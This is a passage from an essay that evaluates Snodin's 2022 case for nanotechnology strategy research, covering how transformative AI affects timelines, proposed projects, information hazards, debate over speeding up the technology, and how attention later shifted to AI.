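The figures in the last column are the roughest. Fast progress in AI would also mean earlier arrival of the weaker AI systems that Snodin hoped might speed up chemistry, so the chance of nanotechnology coming first might fall less than it does in the table. Even so, at a 50% chance of TAI, about nine-tenths of the total comes from futures in which TAI arrives first.

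### How fast could TAI build it?

The 40% estimate has the least evidence behind it. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. If she is right, 40% is much too low for a feasible technology. Epoch AI replies that such claims treat a shortage of very able workers as the main obstacle, and that almost nobody has worked out how hard the technologies would be to develop.

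To find out, Epoch AI proposes that a researcher define one technology concretely, state assumptions about the AI (how many AI workers there are, how fast they run, what equipment they can operate) and then estimate the time or resources the AIs would need. The assumptions could be modest, because if a billion AIs, each as good as a top human expert, could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they probably could not, the analysis would at least show which further abilities matter. Epoch AI knew of only one public example of such work, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which could double in size within weeks if robot labour were abundant.

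General rates of progress give a cruder estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to do research as well as people would more likely than not compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If such a decade began in 2030, the world of 2040 would have the technology otherwise expected in about 2130. If nanotechnology is feasible, Snodin's median date for it is 2110, which suggests a chance somewhat above 50% that it would arrive by 2040.

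There are two reasons to discount this comparison. Snodin's median already allowed for some acceleration by TAI, so the comparison partly double-counts this effect. Also, a century's progress on average need not mean a century's progress in every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest gains in mathematics, computer science and areas that rely heavily on simulation. They accept that a shortage of laboratory equipment, or experiments that must run one after another, would slow other fields, but they argue that abundant AI labour could design far better experiments and make much more use of simulation. For nanotechnology, better experiments look more promising than simulation, given the critic's doubts about how accurately anyone can simulate the machinery.

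### Is it useful to plan for a world after TAI?

Shorter AI timelines make nanotechnology by 2040 more likely, but they weaken Snodin's argument for strategy research. He reasoned that after transformative AI "everything goes crazy" and plans made beforehand might be of little use. He called this view reasonable but unstable, and acknowledged in a footnote that the case for strategy research looks stronger if such planning has value, because the research would then apply to more possible futures.

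Shorter timelines strengthen the case for this research if planning for nanotechnology after TAI is worth more than about a tenth as much as planning for it before TAI, and weaken the case if it is worth less. At the midpoint of Snodin's range, his figures give a weighted chance of 1.5% plus 3.2% multiplied by the fraction of its value that planning keeps after TAI. With an 80% chance of TAI, and the 40% left as it was, the table gives about 0.4% plus 16% multiplied by the same fraction. The two totals are equal when the fraction is about 9%, and a 50% chance of TAI gives the same threshold. The comparison leaves out other uses of the same people's time, such as AI safety research, which may also become more valuable as TAI gets closer.

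One argument for a very low fraction, which Snodin described to Future Matters as something other people might say, is that AI is "do or die" and that, if humanity survives it, AI can make sure nanotechnology goes well. People who hold this view would rather have nanotechnology after AI than face an additional danger before it. This is a good reason not to hurry nanotechnology, but a weaker reason to leave all the planning until later, because it assumes that whoever controls the AI will want to use it to make nanotechnology go well and will do so in time. Rival states with safe, obedient AI could still race each other to build new weapons.

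MacAskill and Moorhouse examine the general form of this argument, that people should leave every problem except AI alignment to a later, aligned superintelligence. They accept it for some problems, such as searching by hand for new drugs, but give several reasons for preparing early for others:

- The problem may arise before AI is able to help with it.
- Treaties, institutions and the training of people can take years, and superintelligence might not speed them up much.
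- Rivals may agree to share power only while none of them knows who will win. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but the eventual winner would have no reason to make that deal.
- Decision-makers may lack access to AI advice, distrust it or hear only what they want to hear.

Some of these reasons seem to apply to nanotechnology. An agreement to restrict what nanofactories can make would probably take years to negotiate, and states would find it easier to accept before one of them had a working factory. But negotiators would need to know roughly what to restrict and how to check compliance. Snodin thought the technology would probably not look like complex APM, so plans that depend on a particular design would probably fail. Work on who controls very powerful manufacturing, and on how to detect its misuse, depends less on the engineering.

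MacAskill and Moorhouse list APM among the highly destructive technologies that rapid progress could bring. They warn that it could make bioweapons, drones and nuclear arms, as well as new threats such as non-biological viruses. Yet they would leave nanotechnology until later, because they expect it to come late in the period of rapid progress and so see "limited value in preparing now". They still want at least some people to develop expertise, because nanotechnology could affect other problems that need attention sooner. This recommendation is close to Snodin's request for a few researchers, though their reasons are different.

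Drexler thought nanotechnology would add fairly little to a world that already had TAI. He wrote in the 2024 article that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary", because advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects. In the original version, he told readers they could ignore the prospects it described for most practical purposes. A revised version, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, is slightly more cautious and says readers can largely set those prospects aside "for now". Drexler is the technology's best-known advocate, so this low ranking is notable, even though he was writing for a project on AI policy.

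Later work on the physical economy partly supports Snodin. Binder calculates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs. In *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), a Forethought podcast, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion" in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without human labour, and APM comes last. In this scenario, much of the change Snodin associated with nanotechnology would already be under way when the technology arrived.

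Nanotechnology could still differ from an AI-automated economy in how fast it grows. Machinery that only just met Snodin's threshold could copy itself in three days, about 120 times faster than Binder's economy doubles. The similarity Drexler pointed to is also stronger for wealth than for weapons. An automated economy would need mines, power stations and factories, which governments can find and inspect. An unrestricted desktop nanofactory might let a small group make weapons without any of these facilities.

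## What research did he call for, and how was the proposal received?

In 2022 hardly anyone was studying how society should handle a machine like that. Snodin estimated that, at any given time over the previous five years, longtermists had devoted the equivalent of between zero and half a full-time worker to nanotechnology strategy. Much of that was probably his own work, since he had put in nine months of full-time effort over roughly 20 months, an average of 0.45 of a full-time worker. He knew of nobody else in effective altruism who was spending a significant part of their time on the subject or planning to.

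Outside the movement, he thought the Foresight Institute had perhaps 0.2–0.6 full-time equivalents (FTE) working in the broad area. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had once been active, but he knew of no recent work from either. Together his ranges give 0.2–1.1 FTE, while he guessed that spending on building the technology was $10–100 million a year.

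The main earlier work he knew of within effective altruism was Open Philanthropy's 2015 report, which was based mainly on conversations with five people. He also listed Umbrello and Baum's 2018 paper *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, which assessed the likely effects of APM on wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel. He thought much of the other public work was low quality.

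### Why attention moved to AI

A lack of work on a cause counts in its favour if people have overlooked it, but not if they looked into it and found little. Nanotechnology had once been prominent. Future Matters pointed out to Snodin that Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper introducing the idea of existential risk discussed it at greater length than AI or biotechnology, whereas *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on the same subject, has about one page on it. Ord had told Snodin that he wrote little about it because the field was still quite speculative.

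Snodin attributed the greater interest in AI mainly to nanotechnology's very slow progress and AI's very fast progress. He thought chance might also have played a part, if a few influential people happened to become more interested in AI. He did not want as many people working on nanotechnology as on AI, but he said the number "shouldn't be zero".

William MacAskill gave a less favourable explanation in a 2018 talk, *Why should effective altruists embrace uncertainty?* He said that his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute had once regarded APM as an existential risk but had come to see the argument as "very much overblown", though he did not say what had changed their minds.

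If the danger was overblown, the neglect is deserved, but if progress was merely slow, someone has to notice when it speeds up, and people should then return to the subject. MacAskill does not seem to have dismissed the danger for good, since he and Moorhouse included APM in their 2025 list of highly destructive technologies.

### Three projects

Snodin suggested three pieces of work that someone could start at once.

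One of Snodin's suggestions was to imagine knowing that advanced nanotechnology would arrive in 2032, ten years after he was writing, and to ask well-informed people in effective altruism what they would do. Where they agreed, their answers might point to something worth doing immediately. The answers would also provide a backup plan in case the technology turned out to be close, and the exercise would give people practice thinking about such problems.

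Snodin also called for forecasting. Researchers would decide which effects of complex APM matter most, work out what capabilities the technology would need to cause each one, and use past trends and their own technical judgement to estimate when it could have them. Forecasting each effect separately would be more useful than estimating a single arrival date, because effects on AI might come well before effects on weapons. The results would help people decide how much effort the field deserves compared with other causes, and which parts of it to study first.

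The last was to watch for signs of unexpectedly fast progress. Someone would identify the most relevant research groups, the main bottlenecks and the breakthroughs that would remove them, and then follow the news. The carbon structures that Cowie and colleagues built in 2026 show why such a list would help. Without one drawn up in advance, it is hard to tell whether a striking result means that the field is speeding up or continuing at the same pace.

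These projects would produce plans and forecasts, and any effect on the world would come later. Snodin mentioned three kinds of action that might follow: speeding up research areas that make the technology safer, advising governments on regulation and monitoring, and becoming a major early investor or founder to influence how the technology develops. The reader who had worked at a nanotechnology startup thought the main need was for better think tanks to advise politicians on military and political questions. He also saw some need for technical knowledge about enforcing arms-control treaties and for more research on grey goo. He added that the think-tank work requires rather different skills from his own or those of most effective altruists.

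### Can anyone make progress yet?

Snodin conceded that "tangible interventions are notably absent right now", but he still expected progress, partly because so few people had looked that nobody could rule out easy and valuable discoveries. Because the world was paying little attention, he thought a small group could prepare to advise governments at a critical moment. He also expected methods and findings to carry over between this research and work on AI governance and biosecurity, which also aim to make powerful new technologies go well.

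The argument from unexplored territory is weak, because it would apply equally to any subject that nobody has studied. Snodin also thought nanotechnology might be easier to analyse in advance than artificial general intelligence, because APM was arguably a more plausible blueprint for advanced nanotechnology than current machine learning was for general intelligence. That argument is weaker now, because machine learning has since advanced AI much further than nanotechnology has progressed. Even in 2022, the comparison conflicted with his own doubt that advanced nanotechnology would look like complex APM.

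### The argument for waiting

Snodin's expectations about how the technology would develop are a strong reason to hold off on working on it for now. In the median case, he expected development to be extremely obvious for many years, with companies and universities taking part much as they do in AI. He thought a huge secret programme like the Manhattan Project was very unlikely, and that even then informed people would probably notice that the relevant academics had suddenly stopped publishing. The experts who spoke to Open Philanthropy in 2015 similarly thought that, barring a secret project, a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely. Open Philanthropy's staff added that it might be better to leave policy research until scientists agreed on whether APM was feasible.

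But Snodin's proposal depends on the small chance of arrival by 2040, not on the median case. He noted that if the technology does arrive that soon, it will probably be because progress was surprisingly fast. The warning period would then be shorter too. This makes waiting riskier than it would be in the median case, and it favours monitoring in particular, because a long period of visible progress helps only if someone is tracking it.

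How much people would lose by waiting also depends on whether the research has to proceed in sequence, which Snodin left open. There would be little reason to start early if many people could do all of it at once when progress picked up, but adding people cannot make up for a late start if later work has to build on earlier work. Snodin was very uncertain but thought the work was probably at least somewhat sequential, because a new subject needs basic concepts and newcomers need time to learn it. He also guessed that being among the first to act could be fairly valuable. He recommended spending relatively little on foundations now, watching progress carefully and being ready to expand quickly.

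He also considered whether a little more research would remove the case for doing any. The chance of the technology arriving within 20 years might look worth attention only because nobody had examined it properly. He answered that this is an argument about which project to do first, not against the whole field. This is reasonable, but it implies that forecasting should come before the 2032 exercise, since a low enough forecast would make the exercise unnecessary. Snodin seemed to accept this in his exchange with the critic who put the chance below one in 10,000 and thought full-time work premature. He said that convincing him, or major funders, that the critic was right would be pretty valuable, and that he might be very keen to support an attempt.

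### How many people, and which ones

In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin suggested having two or three people each spend at least half their time on the subject within three years (by 2025), or at least 1–1.5 full-time equivalents (FTE). He suggested perhaps 4 FTE within five years.

This is a small request. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on effective altruist causes, spent about $721,000 on 54.5 months of research by Snodin's team in 2022, or nearly $160,000 per person per year. At that rate, four people would cost about $640,000 a year. The low cost makes it easier to justify work on an unlikely event, though suitable people may be harder to find than the money.

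Snodin also ranked nanotechnology strategy a bit below biological risk, AI safety and AI governance for an aspiring researcher equally suited to all four. He thought the field could find enough people who were better suited to it than to anything else, so it did not need those who would do equally well elsewhere. He had in mind people with a background in physics, chemistry, biology or materials science, ideally with a doctorate, and people who had done strategic research on other causes. They would need good judgement and to be willing to do work that outsiders might find hard to assess, partly because some of it would have to stay private.

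### How the research could do harm

Snodin worried that the research might speed up the technology. Few people were discussing it, so even modest publicity could noticeably increase interest in building it, and visibly faster progress would then attract more researchers and money. He thought emphasising military uses would be particularly undesirable because it might push developers towards weapons.

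Some findings would also be information hazards, meaning they are true but could cause harm if they spread. Snodin's examples included maps of the technical routes to advanced nanotechnology and scenarios for how a research field might form. His own projects raise the same problem, because good forecasts and monitoring lists have to identify the remaining steps and bottlenecks, which would help developers decide what to work on next. Researchers could keep such results private, but Snodin saw advantages in publishing, and he had found it very helpful to exchange ideas with people who wanted to speed up the technology.

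Poor early work could also do lasting damage. Researchers might settle on bad concepts, or approach policymakers so clumsily that the policymakers refused to listen later. They might recommend a policy that looked good after a brief investigation but turned out to be harmful and hard to reverse. They might also wrongly conclude that faster progress was desirable, and act on that belief.

Snodin's remedies were sound judgement, a network of people to consult, and attention to the "unilateralist's curse". The curse is that when several people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone and has probably overestimated the benefits. Funders could also ask researchers not to share work outside a trusted circle without approval from particular people.

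Snodin admitted he was still confused about which forms of acceleration would be harmful and whether some would be harmless. This is a significant gap, because he hoped the research might lead to actions such as speeding up work that promotes safety, and he gave no example of such work.

### A dispute about building it quickly

A commenter from NanoLab objected to this caution, writing that NanoLab favoured an "aggressive (but of course risk-aware)" strategy of building APM quickly and safely for the benefit of humanity. The commenter complained that Snodin treated the technology's importance as a reason for longtermists to avoid working on it, keep quiet about it and study its risks in secret. In the commenter's view, this gave no value to improving or saving billions of lives, or to preventing a collapse caused by climate change or resource exhaustion.

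A reader named Michael, rather than Snodin, replied. He thought it was probably a bad idea to speed up APM before people had done more research on whether they should, though that research might eventually favour it. He wrote that speeding up a powerful technology is often good for the world, but that anyone who proposes it should remain uncertain and open to changing their mind. He also asked which of Snodin's specific points the commenter rejected. After the commenter joked about ending up on a longtermist "kill list", the discussion turned to manners, and a moderator took Michael's side.

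The commenter misdescribed the proposal, since Snodin had published it openly, asked more people to join him and wanted only some findings kept private. But the complaint about benefits has some merit. Snodin put medicine, cheap energy, economic growth and carbon dioxide removal in an appendix, under effects that were "(perhaps) less important". That ranking follows from longtermism, which holds that a delay of some decades matters much less than even a small change in the risk of extinction. A delay could also mean a great many deaths, which matters more to someone who gives more weight to people alive now. Neither side estimated how many people would die because of a delay, or how likely the technology was to deliver the benefits.

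Michael's reply also assumes that people would use the extra time to find out whether the technology would be good or bad, which later events have made doubtful. If nobody studies the question, waiting delays any benefits and the world learns little. Drexler's change of mind suggests that study can make a difference. According to MacAskill, Drexler promoted APM for decades as a route to abundance and then became unsure whether it would be good or bad.

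### The 80,000 Hours profile

Future Matters recommended the proposal that May as an excellent overview of a subject that had recently received limited attention from longtermists. In July 2022 Benjamin Hilton published a profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers addressing pressing global problems. He drew mainly on Snodin's post and Open Philanthropy's report, and rated the problem "potentially top depending on fit".

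Hilton called for more researchers than Snodin had, writing that at least two or three people should be working on the issue full time. That is twice the minimum implied by Snodin's three-year target, and Hilton gave no separate argument for the higher number. He also attributed to Snodin an estimate of about one full-time equivalent working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. That is above Snodin's range for longtermists, but close to the top of his range when the Foresight Institute is included.

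Because Snodin had warned against publicity, one reader asked whether there had been an evaluation of the possible harm of publishing such an article for people unfamiliar with effective altruism. Hilton replied, "Yes, there was!", without describing it. Another reader was wary of information hazards but thought the article was a solid version if publishing anything on the subject was reasonable.

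In another comment on Hilton's profile, Will Aldred gave an example of a question that strategy researchers might study. He quoted a review in which Michael Aird suggested that APM could let nuclear-armed states build thousands more warheads, and that even the expectation of APM might unsettle relations between those states before anyone had built it. However, some nuclear powers could already make many more warheads than they have, and choose not to. Aird thought that North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps India might behave differently, because they may already be building weapons about as fast as their economies allow.

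### What happened after 2022

*A new database of nanotechnology strategy resources*, which Snodin posted in November 2022, announced a collection of more than 40 articles that he and his colleague Marie Davidsen Buhl had compiled. They sorted the articles by relevance to newcomers. The database would save new researchers time, but it was not one of his three projects. The announcement is the last post on nanotechnology that the Forum lists under his name.

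In May 2022, Snodin expected to spend about 25% of his time on nanotechnology strategy over the next 12 months, with perhaps a 50% chance of spending hardly any. Those figures imply that he expected to spend about half his time on it if he continued. He probably spent well under 25%. He spent most of April to September 2022 setting up Pathfinder, a service that helps mid-career professionals find high-impact work, and in August one commenter on Hilton's profile believed that Snodin was not working on APM and had no particular plans to.

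By 2023 Snodin was leading the team, now renamed the Existential Security team. In *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's Strategy for 2023* (2023), he planned for its members to spend 65% of their time helping to launch longtermist projects, 25% on broad strategic questions and 10% on whatever opportunities came up. He mentioned nanotechnology only as an example of how the team had used this kind of flexible time in 2022. In June he dropped the two smaller categories and limited the new projects to AI, because most of the promising ideas concerned AI and some of those seemed to have become more tractable.

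Snodin, now Benedict Bruckamp, later worked at the UK AI Security Institute and then as a contractor for METR, which evaluates AI models. He now leads model evaluations at SaferAI. In 2022 he expected to spend about 40% of his time over five years on nanotechnology strategy, or two years of full-time work. With five months of that period left, he is very unlikely to come close. His move to AI fits his ranking of the fields, but it counts against his recruitment argument, because his doctorate and two years' experience of the subject made him the sort of person he had expected to be better suited to nanotechnology than to anything else.

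By December 2025, 80,000 Hours had also lowered its rating from "potentially top depending on fit" to "sometimes recommended", though the profile still asked for two or three full-time people and gave Snodin's 2022 probabilities. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), the organisation said it was reorganising its list around the possibility of artificial general intelligence arriving by 2030. APM is not among the nine entries from the list that Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduced in January. In March, 80,000 Hours still did not include APM among its main problems. The nearest entry was the danger of people using AI to create new and catastrophically dangerous weapons.

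This lower rating is weak evidence about nanotechnology itself. 80,000 Hours reported no new finding about APM, and it has not actively investigated problems unrelated to advanced AI since April 2025. It acknowledges that its views on such problems are likely to become out of date.

The Foresight Institute is still active, but it mostly supports building the technology, which Snodin distinguishes from making its arrival go well. Its *Nanotechnology* page lists grants, prizes, seminars and seven fellowships a year to help scientists advance molecular machines. Snodin's three-year target date passed in May 2025, and there is no public sign that anyone now spends at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy.
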